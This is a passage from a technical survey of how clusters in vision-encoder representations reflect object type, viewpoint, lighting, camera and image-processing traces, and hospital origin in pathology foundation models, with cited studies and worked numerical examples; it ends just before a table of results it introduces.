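ViT-B trails ResNet-50 by 11 and 16 points. A network that often confuses birds with reptiles will probably have worse features for telling one bird from another, so ViT-B's lower accuracy could explain its poorer clusters. The dataset also has only about 68,000 training images, and vision transformers usually need many more. The result is therefore weak evidence about large pretrained transformers such as DINOv2, whose clusters matched object shape almost perfectly on Clevr-4.

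### Why training runs disagree

The disagreement between training runs mentioned earlier comes from the BREEDS study. For each layer, the AMI was nearly the same in all three runs, but the ARI between the clusterings of two runs was usually low.

Weak recovery alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a superclass has two equal subclasses, and each run puts 70 per cent of the images in the right cluster, with independent errors. Each clustering then has an ARI of 0.16 with the true subclasses. Two runs agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the images, so the ARI between them is 0.03. If each run gets 95 per cent right, the ARI is 0.81 with the true subclasses and 0.66 between runs. The one clear exception in the study fits this explanation. In the last layers of the networks trained on shuffled superclasses, where the subclasses were easiest to recover, the runs also agreed well.

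Low agreement between runs also helps to interpret the poor scores on natural superclasses. A low AMI could mean that the clusters follow some other attribute, such as the background. But if they had followed the same attribute in every run, the runs would have agreed, as SeLa and MoCo did when they separated indoor from beach volleyball. So either the clusters were mostly noise, or they followed different attributes in each run. An analyst can check for both problems by repeating the clustering on a second training run, though this is rarely affordable for the largest encoders.

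### Object clusters without labels

An early attempt to learn object types without labels used the clusters themselves as the training target. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, introduced DeepCluster, which repeats two steps:

1. Run the network on all the training images and sort their vectors into k groups with k-means.
2. Treat each image's group number as its label, and train the network to predict it from randomly cropped and flipped copies.

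The procedure starts from a network with random weights, whose filters already preserve some of the structure of a picture. A small classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of a random network picks the correct one of 1,000 ImageNet classes 12 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. DeepCluster strengthens this weak signal in each round. Without safeguards, the network could also learn to map every image to the same point. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues split a randomly chosen group whenever another became empty, and drew training images equally from all groups.

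As training continued, the groups matched the ImageNet classes more closely, but they never stopped changing. Caron and colleagues compared the groups from successive rounds using normalised mutual information, which is similar to AMI but doesn't correct for chance. It levelled off below 0.8, where 1 would mean no change. The features were most useful for a separate classification task when k was 10,000, although ImageNet has only 1,000 classes.

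DeepCluster trains a network to form tight clusters, so their tightness proves nothing. Their growing match with object classes is informative, because training never used the class labels. But the researchers' choices probably contributed to this match. They removed colour from the images before training, because most first-layer filters otherwise captured only colour. They used random crops, which make an object's position in the frame a poor guide to its cluster. They also trained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs that people chose to illustrate object classes. Even so, some units in the last convolutional layer responded more to style, such as a blurred background, than to objects.

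A harder test is whether the clusters match object classes in datasets the encoder has never seen. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* applied this test to encoders trained only on ImageNet, either with labels or with one of four label-free methods. Some of its 26 datasets were similar to ImageNet, while others, such as tumour slides and satellite images, were very different. Encoders trained with labels produced better clusters on the similar datasets, and those trained without labels did better on the very different ones.

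The label-free encoders' clusters got worse as the classes became finer, for instance with individual bird species instead of broad object types. The clusters also degraded more when an object's background didn't match it, so some apparent object clusters probably depend on the background. Fish usually appear in front of water, for example, so photographs of fish may cluster partly because they show water.

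The study left out DINOv2 because its training data overlap with all the common test sets, so its clusters on those sets can't show how it groups unfamiliar images. Other encoders trained on very large collections are likely to have the same problem.

### From colour to content

The same photographs can fall into groups by different attributes at different depths of a network. In *DualToken*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. They ran k-means with 1,000 groups on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once with vectors from layer 6 and once with those from layer 26. Images in the same group shared colours or textures at layer 6 and content at layer 26. One layer 6 group contained window screens and other fine grids, another had scaly surfaces, and others were mostly red or mostly blue.

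This agrees with the rise of subclass AMI with depth in the BREEDS study, but the evidence is only example images. Song and colleagues report no AMI for either layer, and as the previous section showed, people can find a theme in many random groups. Colour and content also overlap, because a cluster of blue images will contain many photographs of the sea. Scoring both layers against the ImageNet classes and a simple measure of colour would show how complete the change is.

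Part of the analysis also covered SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and several other encoders. In each one, the early layers produced similar vectors for a given image and formed a distinct block. This shows where the representation changes but not which attributes it groups images by.

A training experiment gives more indirect evidence. Researchers trained SigLIP 2 to rebuild its input from one layer while keeping its final vectors close to their original values. The encoder still classified 80 per cent of ImageNet images correctly when the source was layer 6 of 24, but only 73 per cent when it was layer 18. When SigLIP was trained only to rebuild the image, layer 26 worked as well as layer 6. Late layers can apparently store colour and texture, but doing so interferes with storing content.

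### What a denoiser groups

Removing noise doesn't require a network to classify objects, so the clusters in denoising networks are a useful comparison. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained such a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its middle block has 512 channels, each responding to a pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The researchers averaged each channel over all positions and many random draws of noise, then used k-means to cluster the images by the resulting 512 numbers.

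Images clustered by the general look of the scene. One cluster contained many kinds of round object, another had athletes and dogs on grass, and another had various sea creatures against blue water. Dogs in the same pose clustered together, whatever their breed. Different cars facing the same way shared a cluster, while similar makes facing different ways did not.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the clusters as well separated because, in 100 random pairs of clusters, the centres were more than two standard deviations apart along the line between them. The ImageNet classes overlapped much more. Neither comparison shows gaps between the clusters. If k-means splits a single bell curve in half, the centres of the halves are about 2.6 times the standard deviation of each half apart, even though the curve has no gap. K-means also forms its groups to be compact, whereas the ImageNet classes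 were not formed that way.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also started k-means from the centres of the ImageNet classes, which should have favoured clusters that matched the classes. The clusters moved away from those centres and again grouped the images by the look of the scene. This is good evidence that the vectors don't differ mainly by object type, but it doesn't show that the network fails to store object type. In the example with ten attributes, the k-means clusters didn't reflect seven attributes that the layer stored well. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also cite earlier work that used the activations of denoisers to classify images with considerable success.

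Differences in scale between channels might explain part of the result. Some channels respond to only a few images, such as those of dog faces or a bird on a branch. Others respond to most images and have larger values on average, and the researchers think these record common features such as brightness and overall layout. If these channels also vary the most, they will dominate the distances that k-means uses. Rescaling every channel to the same variance before clustering would test this.

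Evidence that doesn't depend on k-means supports the emphasis on layout and texture. The researchers used the network to generate new images with the same 512 numbers as a given photograph. The new images had the photograph's overall layout and the same kinds of detail, but the details were in different places. The vector therefore stores these properties whether or not the images form clusters.

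### Labels or photographs

Labels can create clusters that don't match any visible difference between images. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the network's vectors formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end there were 20, although the ten-class structure was still faintly detectable. The two halves of a class, such as airplanes, had no systematic difference, so the network must have memorised the label of each training image. It could not do this for new images, so the extra clusters could exist only among the training images.

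Clusters of held-out images must depend on something in the pictures, although training can still determine which properties affect the clustering. Nguyen and Kornblith found that networks trained on a few broad ImageNet categories correctly grouped many of the classes in unfamiliar datasets, including types of land use in aerial photographs. Training on the finer labels improved these clusters only slightly, except for breeds of cats and dogs, many of which were among the fine labels. Most of the structure in the unfamiliar images therefore didn't depend on training with labels for those classes.

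The clearest evidence that the training objective affects clusters comes from changing the objective of an already trained encoder. In the study of 26 datasets, the researchers started with encoders trained on ImageNet without labels and trained them further on the same images with labels. The encoders' clusters improved on data close to ImageNet, but on the most distant data they became worse than those of encoders trained only with labels or only without them.

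Class clusters in a classifier's last layer mostly reflect its labels when the images come from the training set, and both labels and visual similarity when the images are new. Subclusters within a class are better evidence about the images, for example when airplanes and dogs that share one label form separate groups. Clusters of objects in an encoder trained without labels are also informative, but the denoiser shows that object type doesn't always dominate, even on ImageNet, where nearly every photograph was chosen to show an object.

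## Grouping by viewpoint and lighting

Viewpoint and lighting depend on how someone took a photograph, and a network could in principle classify objects without using either. To test whether one does, researchers need images in which one of these factors changes while the object stays the same. Such images are rare among ordinary photographs but easy to make with computer graphics.

### Splitting the variance between factors

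Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. In each experiment they varied two factors: the model, such as which of 485 cars appeared, and one property of the scene, such as the car's rotation. They passed the images through a trained network and recorded a layer's vector for each one. Let F(θ) be the vector for scene settings θ = (θ₁, θ₂), after subtracting the mean over all images. They then wrote

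F(θ) = F₁(θ₁) + F₂(θ₂) + Δ(θ)

where F₁(θ₁) is the average of F over all images with the same θ₁, F₂(θ₂) is the same for θ₂, and Δ is the residual, meaning whatever the two averages leave unexplained. If the images cover every combination of settings, the three terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

var(F) = var(F₁) + var(F₂) + var(Δ)

Dividing by var(F) gives each factor's share. The method extends to more factors by adding a term for each.

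We can try this on the earlier example of a car at (0, 0) by day and (3, 0) by night, and a pedestrian at (0, 3) by day and (1, 5) by night. The total variance is 6. Object type accounts for 4.25 of it (71 per cent), lighting for 1.25 (21 per cent) and the residual for 0.5 (8 per cent). The residual arises because the change from day to night moves the car by (3, 0) but the pedestrian by (1, 2). It would be zero if both moved by the same vector, so it measures how far the layer is from storing each factor as a consistent direction.

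Aubry and Russell tested AlexNet, the 2012 classifier by Krizhevsky and colleagues, on images of a small black rectangle on a white background, using 36 positions and 12 aspect ratios. Position accounted for 49.8 per cent of the variance at pool5, the output of the last convolutional stage, but 33.9 per cent at fc7, the penultimate layer. Aspect ratio's share rose from 9.5 to 37.0 per cent, and the residual fell from 40.8 to 29.1 per cent. So fc7 depended more on the rectangle's shape and less on its position than pool5 did.

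The 3D models gave a similar result. The table averages over the five object types and three kinds of viewpoint change (rotation, position and scale). Places has the same architecture as AlexNet but learned to recognise scenes, and VGG here is an early network from the Oxford group of that name.

| Network and layer | Viewpoint | Choice of model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
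| AlexNet, fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Places, pool5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| Places, fc7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| VGG, pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG, fc7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |

The viewpoint column understates how much viewpoint matters because it counts only the part of its effect that is the same for every model. Turning a car changes both the viewpoint term and the residual, which together make up 71 per cent of the variance in AlexNet's pool5 and 51 per cent in fc7, the penultimate layer. Replacing the car while keeping the viewpoint changes the model term and the residual, which together make up 84 per cent in fc7. So the choice of object matters more than the viewpoint in fc7, but moving or turning the object still changes its vector a good deal.

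Aubry and Russell also moved a lamp to 36 positions around each object, but left the figures out of the paper. Their *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* attributes only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance to light in all three networks and describes the networks as largely independent of lighting. But the choice of object accounts for about 75 per cent, which leaves a residual of more than 20 per cent. By the same arithmetic, moving the lamp around a given object accounts for about a quarter of the total variance. Light from the left falls differently on a sports car and a van, so its effects mostly cancel when we average over objects. These networks respond to light, but they don't store its direction in a form common to all objects. Lighting's share of the variance also hardly falls between pool5 and fc7, unlike that of viewpoint.

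How much colour matters depends on the task the network learned. In AlexNet's fc7 layer, the object's colour had a share of 24 per cent and the background's 14 per cent. In the same layer of the scene network, each had a share of 35 per cent. Aubry and Russell suggest that the background's colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the object in front of it.

The same trends are less clear in real photographs. The preprint of *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* includes a test on 80 objects, each photographed from 41 viewpoints. Rotation's share fell only from 35.4 per cent at pool5 to 29.5 per cent at fc7.

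These shares help predict what k-means will do, since it tends to split the images by whatever has the largest variance. Variance affects nearest-neighbour searches in the same way. When Aubry and Russell matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to their closest renderings, the orientation was right to within 20 degrees for 60 per cent of them at pool5 but only 26 per cent at fc7. Guessing would give about 11 per cent if the chairs faced every way equally often. But a variance share doesn't show whether there are gaps between groups of images, since two tight clumps, a straight band and a ring can all have the same variance.

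### A nested map of faces

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, describe viewpoint and lighting as levels of a hierarchy. They studied a 101-layer network trained to recognise people from 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 individuals. For test images, they rendered laser scans of 70 male and 70 female heads from five angles between a frontal view and 60 degrees to the side, once under ambient light and once under a spotlight. The network's top layer produced a vector of 512 numbers for each of the 1,400 images.

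In a t-SNE plot of these vectors, the images split roughly into a male and a female region. Each region contained one group per person, and each group had one subgroup per light. Within a subgroup, the five views lay in order. Hill and colleagues conclude that identity is nested under gender, lighting under identity, and viewpoint under lighting.

In the full space, linear predictors identified the lighting correctly for 95 per cent of the images and the gender for 98 per cent. Their estimates of the viewing angle were off by 6.3 degrees on average, compared with 17 degrees for always answering 30 degrees. Although the network was trained only to tell people apart, its top layer still contained information about viewpoint and lighting.

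The measurements don't establish the nesting, though, and a simpler structure would produce the same plot. Suppose a layer stores identity, light and angle as independent directions, with two people typically 10 units apart, the two lights 3 apart and neighbouring angles 1 apart. Light then adds the same vector to every face, but each person's images still form a group with two subgroups, one for each light, simply because the differences vary in size. A linear predictor for light succeeds with one boundary for all the faces, which fits this account well.

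Hill and colleagues also used the scans to make caricatures, which exaggerate what is distinctive about a face, and "anti-caricatures", which move it towards the average. The anti-caricatures closest to the average no longer grouped by person. They grouped with other people's faces of the same gender, lighting and viewpoint. We should expect this if making people's faces more alike leaves lighting and viewpoint as the largest remaining differences.

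### Gaps left by the sampling

The subgroups for the two lights have a more basic problem. Hill and colleagues used only two lights, so no images could have fallen between them. Suppose a layer records brightness as a position from 0 to 10 on a line. If the test images use only the settings 0 and 10, the points form two clusters with a silhouette of 1. If the images come from a lamp that dims smoothly, the points from the same unchanged network fill the line evenly.

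Collections of photographs have such gaps too, because people don't photograph all conditions equally often. Dogariu and Zhang (2023), in *Appearance Codes using Joint Embedding Learning of Multiple Modalities*, trained a small network on driving footage, with one encoder for a scene's appearance and another for its structure. In a t-SNE plot, the appearance vectors formed groups for day, night and fog. But the 16,000 frames were split equally between day and night and came from a limited number of drives, so the gap could have come from the footage. In indoor footage with constant lighting, the appearance vectors formed no groups, while the structure vectors changed continuously with the direction of view.

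Adding settings between the existing ones can help test whether a gap is real. Doubling the number of settings will roughly halve the largest step between neighbouring points if the layer responds smoothly, but will hardly change it if there is a real jump. With very fine settings, even a jump will turn into a fast transition, because a network's output changes continuously with the input pixels. A cluster boundary is then a range of settings over which the representation changes so quickly that few images fall within it.

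Photographs of objects on a turntable come close to this kind of dense sampling. In *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs*, Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015) used photographs of household objects taken all the way round from three heights. They left out objects such as plain balls, which look the same from every side. The views of one object should form a closed curve, and they tested whether AlexNet keeps this curve or shrinks it to a point. To do this, they compared each object's points with an ideal circle and counted how many directions the points spread along.

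The curves matched the circle best at pool5 and collapsed substantially only in the final layer, which computes the class scores. In the two layers before it, using an image's nine nearest neighbours instead of one hardly reduced the accuracy of guessing the object's category, but clearly reduced the accuracy of guessing its pose. This is what we would expect if each object has its own curve, since the extra neighbours would be other views of the same object.

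Training the network further on object categories reduced the curves in the final layer almost to lines. It also slightly improved the pose information in the preceding layers, although the training used no pose labels. The fit to a circle is an average, so none of these measurements rules out a few abrupt steps along the curves.

A network trained to estimate viewpoint can arrange images very differently from one trained to detect objects. *Render for CNN* (2015) compares t-SNE plots of car images from two such networks. Features from R-CNN, an object detector, showed no obvious pattern by viewpoint. Features from the viewpoint network formed a double loop, with opposite views, such as 0 and 180 degrees, pulled towards each other. The paper divides the angles into eight ranges and calls each one a cluster, but these clusters come from the labels, and a loop has no natural boundaries between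 them.

### Views where the representation jumps

Newer work looks directly for abrupt steps. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how much a representation changes when the camera moves slightly. For a view v with neighbouring views N(v), their instability score is

ins(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ d(f(v), f(u))

where the sum runs over the neighbours u, f gives the representation, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. They computed it for nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP. One of their two datasets had 8,200 household products, each rendered from 72 angles 5 degrees apart. The other consisted of real videos in which people walked around an object.

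In CLIP, some objects, such as a wooden side table, had no unstable views. A painting had two, both exactly from the side, where it appeared as a thin strip. Researchers call such views accidental because a coincidence of alignment hides the object's shape. A gap in the latent space at these angles reflects a real change in what is visible. A cushion also had an unstable view, but without any such alignment. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute cases like this to views that are rare in the training data.

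The researchers used clustering to separate the two kinds. For each encoder, they marked the 3 per cent of views with the highest instability scores as unstable, split these into two groups with k-means, and called the group with the higher silhouette accidental. A person then labelled 1,000 accidental and 1,000 other views from the product dataset. On average, the encoders' labels matched the person's for 78 per cent of the views. When the researchers ignored the clusters and called every unstable view accidental, the match rose to 90 per cent. The instability score was a good sign of an accidental view, and adding k-means made the labels less accurate, presumably because it put many accidental views in the other group.

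The encoders also disagreed about which views belonged in the other group, the supposedly rare ones. For each pair of encoders, the overlap in a category is the number of views that both put there divided by the number that either did. It averaged only 0.12 for the supposedly rare views, compared with 0.52 for accidental views. The overlap for stable views was 0.99, but two encoders that each marked a random 3 per cent of views as unstable would reach 0.94. An accidental view depends mostly on the object and the camera, so it makes sense that the encoders agree more often about accidental views than about the supposedly rare ones.

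Labels read from these vectors are less accurate when the view is unstable. With DINOv2, a linear classifier identified 95 per cent of the products correctly from stable views, 76 per cent from views assumed to be rare and 72 per cent from accidental ones. Some errors on accidental views are unavoidable, since a painting seen from the side may not show enough to identify it.

### One plane for viewing direction

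Even a smooth curve of viewpoints may reflect simple facts about the picture, such as an object's position or apparent size. Ding (2026) designed the scenes in *Beyond the Training Cameras* to remove the most obvious of these. Each scene has a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves around them, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the spheres' centres on the same two pixels. Perspective, shading and shadows still change with the horizontal viewing direction, α.

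Ding tested eight pretrained models without further training. For each image, the analysis takes the average vector a over a small square on the red sphere and b over the same square on the blue one, and computes a − b. Subtracting the mean over all views along a camera path removes whatever stays constant in the scene. The remaining vector h is then fitted as

h ≈ W (cos α, sin α)

where W is one matrix for all scenes. Its two columns span a plane, and a perfect fit would place the views on an ellipse in that plane. In the table, "variance explained" is the share of the variance of h that this plane accounts for in eight new scenes. The last two columns give the average error in degrees when a linear readout estimates α from a single image. They separate camera positions close to those used to fit the readout from positions well outside them.

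| Model | Variance explained | Error, nearby cameras | Error, distant cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α (image generator) | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (image generator) | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 (image generator) | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
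| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Measured spheres and shadows, no vision model | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

The last row comes from a small network that receives only measurements of the visible spheres and shadows. It does as well as the vision models near the original cameras but fails further away, where guessing would give an error of 90 degrees. Tests near the original cameras therefore can't show whether the models store more than these measurements. Seven of the eight models remain accurate at the distant positions. These positions are new to the readout, but the models may have seen similar views in their own training.

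A good fit to a plane doesn't rule out clusters. If a layer sorted evenly spread directions into four tight clumps around a circle, the cosine and sine would still explain 81 per cent of the variance, more than in seven of these models. The readouts are more informative, because the best possible readout from four tight clumps would be off by 22.5 degrees on average. An average error of 4.5 degrees would need at least 20 clumps, which are better described as a ring.

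Any property that changes smoothly as the camera goes round will vary partly within a plane. The surprising part, as Ding points out, is that the same plane works for different scenes. Lighting also barely disturbs how PixArt-α stores viewpoint. When the lamp's position varied from scene to scene, the model's new plane largely overlapped with the original one (0.90, where 1 means identical), and its readout was still off by only 8 degrees at distant camera positions. These results don't show how the model stores lighting itself, which recent work has measured much less. One clue is the DINOv2 atoms for illumination that Fel and colleagues found on the register tokens.

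The shared plane weakened in more realistic scenes. Varying the shapes, colours, floor and light together reduced the variance it explained in PixArt-α from 63 to 31 per cent, both measured at a lower noise level than in the table. With pairs of scanned household objects, no model had a strong shared plane, and the plane explained almost no variance in new scenes. Each pair of objects still had its own plane, and readouts fitted to one pair gave the direction to within a few degrees near the original cameras but failed at distant positions. Readouts fitted across many pairs did better in some models, with errors of about 14 degrees in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 20 in MAE. For real objects, the evidence favours a separate curve for each scene over one direction code for all of them, much as each object on Bakry and colleagues' turntable had its own curve.

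Ding also edited the plane in PixArt-α, using the sphere scenes. Replacing the two coordinates at block 6 with their average raised the error of a readout at the next block from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing six other directions with at least as much variance raised it only to 9 degrees. So later blocks get much of their information about the viewing direction through this plane.

However, changing the values in the plane did not turn the camera. Ding had the model regenerate existing scenes while holding the plane at the values for a view 90 or 180 degrees away. In the eight scenes the model could reproduce faithfully, the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture changed, but the view never moved by more than about 7 degrees. Another method altered the image at each step to move the readout towards the desired direction. The readout often moved that way, but mainly because the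 spheres changed colour. The plane is located at the spheres, while the picture's perspective also depends on the floor and background. A name such as "viewing direction" describes what someone can read from the plane, but it would mislead anyone who expected to steer the view with it.

### What augmentations teach an encoder to discard

Training can also be designed to remove some of this information through augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping or mirroring them. An augmentation called colour jitter changes brightness, contrast and colour. When a classifier is trained this way, each altered image keeps its label, so the network learns to give the same answer despite the change. In the label-free method described earlier, the network learns to match two augmented versions of one photograph.

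A small calculation shows how jitter makes the network less likely to store brightness. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is w times an image's brightness, brightness has a standard deviation of 1 across the photographs, and jitter adds random noise to each image's brightness.

| Standard deviation of the jitter | Typical difference between two copies | Typical difference between two photographs |
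|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14w | 1.42w |
| 2 | 2.83w | 3.16w |

When jitter is weak, brightness is very useful for matching an image to its other copy, so training favours keeping it. Strong jitter makes two copies differ in brightness almost as much as two unrelated photographs do. The brightness coordinate then pushes the copies apart without helping to distinguish different photographs, so training tends to shrink its weight w towards zero.

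The network learns to ignore only the kinds of change that the augmentation makes. Colour jitter can darken a whole street, but it can't move a shadow, switch on a headlight or light a face from the other side. An encoder trained with strong jitter may therefore still separate day from night by lit windows and street lamps. AlexNet was trained on mirrored images, which teach a network to treat left and right alike. This probably helps explain why Aubry and Russell also found that its first fully connected layer represented left-facing and right-facing chairs in much the same way. But no crop or mirror image shows the back of a car photographed from the front, which may be one reason viewing direction remains so easy to read in current encoders.

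Results suggest that colour jitter weakens grouping by colour but doesn't eliminate it. K-means on Clevr-4 recovered colour far better from MAE's vectors than from DINOv2's, possibly because DINOv2's training includes colour jitter and MAE's standard training does not, although the two models differ in many other ways. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINO, DINO paired images by colour and style, even though its usual training also includes colour jitter. The training objective applies only to the network's final output, often after a few extra layers that researchers later remove, so the layers they analyse can keep information that the output has lost.

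The variance decomposition can measure what a particular layer has discarded. For example, the engineer could take 500 street photographs, make 20 versions of each with different brightness, and compute the shares of variance. If the shares for brightness and the residual add up to almost zero, the layer has discarded overall brightness, and a split between her day and night photographs must come from something else. Editing the brightness doesn't change the shadows or the position of the sun, so she would have to render the streets to test those.

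## Grouping by camera, image processing and place of origin

In one version of the pedestrian example, the gap between the engineer's day and night photographs came from two cameras that processed their pictures differently. Studies of widely used encoders have found similar effects from differences in camera, image file and, most clearly, the hospital an image came from.

### Traces of the camera and the file

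Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested what 47 encoders store about how a picture was taken and later processed. The encoders included classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, encoders trained without labels, such as DINOv2, and image-text encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP.

To study processing, the researchers gave each photograph a randomly chosen setting. The settings covered six kinds of JPEG compression, three strengths of sharpening, three image sizes and four methods of interpolation, the formula that computes new pixels when software resizes a picture. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the setting from each encoder's vectors. On ImageNet photographs, probes on image-text encoders could exceed 80 per cent accuracy for compression, sharpening and size, compared with 17, 33 and 33 per cent for guessing. Interpolation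 was the hardest to predict, and settings were generally hardest to predict from encoders trained without labels.

Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. The researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data, and split them so that no photographer's pictures were in both the training and test sets. They also masked the central 95 per cent of every picture, which left the encoders unable to recognise ImageNet objects. Probes on the image-text encoders could still identify the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20 per cent of the time for every encoder, and more than 30 per cent for some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. The probes did better on whole pictures, presumably because the subject of a photograph is also a clue to the camera.

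Information about the camera also affects which images lie close together. In one version of CLIP, 70 per cent of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The figure was 54 per cent for DINOv2, and we would expect about 50 per cent if the two types were equally common and the camera made no difference. The comparison used whole pictures, so similar subjects probably account for part of CLIP's 70 per cent. A t-SNE plot of CLIP's vectors has regions dominated by one camera type, but neighbourhoods can be mixed 70 to 30 without any gap between the types. The study therefore shows that CLIP tends to place photographs from the same type of camera near each other, but not that they form separate clusters.

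### When a trace competes with the content

Even a slight sensitivity to image processing can change a classification. Suppose that, when all the images are compressed the same way, an encoder places a photograph of a dog at a squared distance of 10 from the nearest other dog and 13 from the nearest wolf, and that a difference in compression adds 4. If only the other dog's photograph is compressed differently, its squared distance rises to 14, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels the first dog a wolf.

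| Compression of the other images | Distance to dog | Distance to wolf | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test photograph | 10 | 13 | Dog |
| Different from the test photograph | 14 | 17 | Dog |
| Dogs the same, wolves different | 10 | 17 | Dog |
| Dogs different, wolves the same | 14 | 13 | Wolf |

Changing the compression of all the other images does not change their order. The order changes only in the last row, where compression and content have opposite effects on it.

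Ramos and colleagues ran all four of these conditions on ImageNet and on a collection of animal and plant photographs, using a classifier that takes a vote among the nearest training images, and saw the same pattern. Accuracy fell only slightly when the training images all had a different setting from the test image, or had random settings. It changed much more when the setting agreed with the content or conflicted with it. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation had almost no effect. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, and encoders trained without labels were the least. A standard robustness test, which degrades all the test images in the same way, would have missed most of these effects.

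The two conditions with large effects are artificial, because the researchers had to build a new training set for every test image. Their camera experiment is closer to ordinary use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other things. All 47 encoders did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder was almost perfect when they came from the other type, but found the partner less than 85 per cent of the time when they came from the same type. Subject matter can't explain this result, because both photographs in a pair show the same scene. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) has since turned these experiments into standard measures of how well an encoder's vectors reveal such settings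 and how much the settings interfere with recognising content.

The researchers suspected that augmentation explained why encoders trained without labels were less sensitive. To test this, they trained CLIP-style models on the same collection of images and captions with and without colour jitter, random conversion to grey and blurring. Augmentation greatly reduced both the information about processing that a probe could recover and the effect of processing on classification. It reduced information about the camera less consistently. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP doesn't use heavy augmentation and still stores less information about JPEG compression than some other image-text encoders.

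### Hospitals in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of stained tissue, which many hospitals now scan. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to the disease. Each hospital has its own combination of these, so its slides have a characteristic look. Developers have trained large encoders, called foundation models, on such slides, mostly without labels.

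In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten of these encoders. They took 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types, supplied by five medical centres, with 100 patches for each of the 20 available combinations. Their robustness index compares two counts:

Rₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of patch i, y is the cancer type, c is the centre, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, that patch alone would give 0.75. With k = 50, Virchow2 scored 1.2, Virchow and UNI2-h 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1.

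In this collection, the cancer types and the centres happen to have the same group sizes (500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 patches). An encoder that scattered the patches at random would therefore score 1, higher than any other encoder except Virchow2. So the index measures the balance between the cancer-type and centre signals, not whether an encoder is useful.

A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's encodings correctly identified the centre that a patch came from 99.3 per cent of the time, and the cancer type 83.0 per cent of the time. With Virchow2, the figures were 95.7 and 78.6 per cent. Cancer type is harder to identify because some patches contain too little tissue, whereas staining, which helps identify the centre, affects every patch. But in a t-SNE plot of Phikon-v2's encodings, the patches also formed almost perfect clusters by centre, and neighbour counts in the full space support this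 grouping.

K-means can produce the same split. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) clustered patches of five slides from three sources and found that each of UNI2-h's clusters was specific to one source, apart from some background. Clusters from the paper's own method followed tissue type across all the slides. At least one source must have supplied only one slide, so its clusters could reflect the patient as easily as the laboratory.

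### From counts to distances

In a larger comparison, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested. Their revised index counts only neighbours that share either the class or the centre, but not both. This improves on the original ratio, which patches from the same slide would pull towards 1 because they share both.

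The revised index compared encoders on different patches, according to *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026). On Camelyon, the largest of the paper's three patch collections, only 10 to 46 per cent of patches had any neighbour that counted, depending on the encoder. Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from each patch until they have found five patches with the same tissue label from other centres, and five with a different label from the same centre. They compare the average distances to the two sets and express the result as a margin between −1 and 1. A positive margin means that the patches with the same tissue label are closer.

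The table shows six of their results on Camelyon. Both accuracy columns measure how often a vote among a patch's nearest neighbours predicts its class correctly, averaged so that every class counts equally. DINOv2 is a control trained on ordinary photographs.

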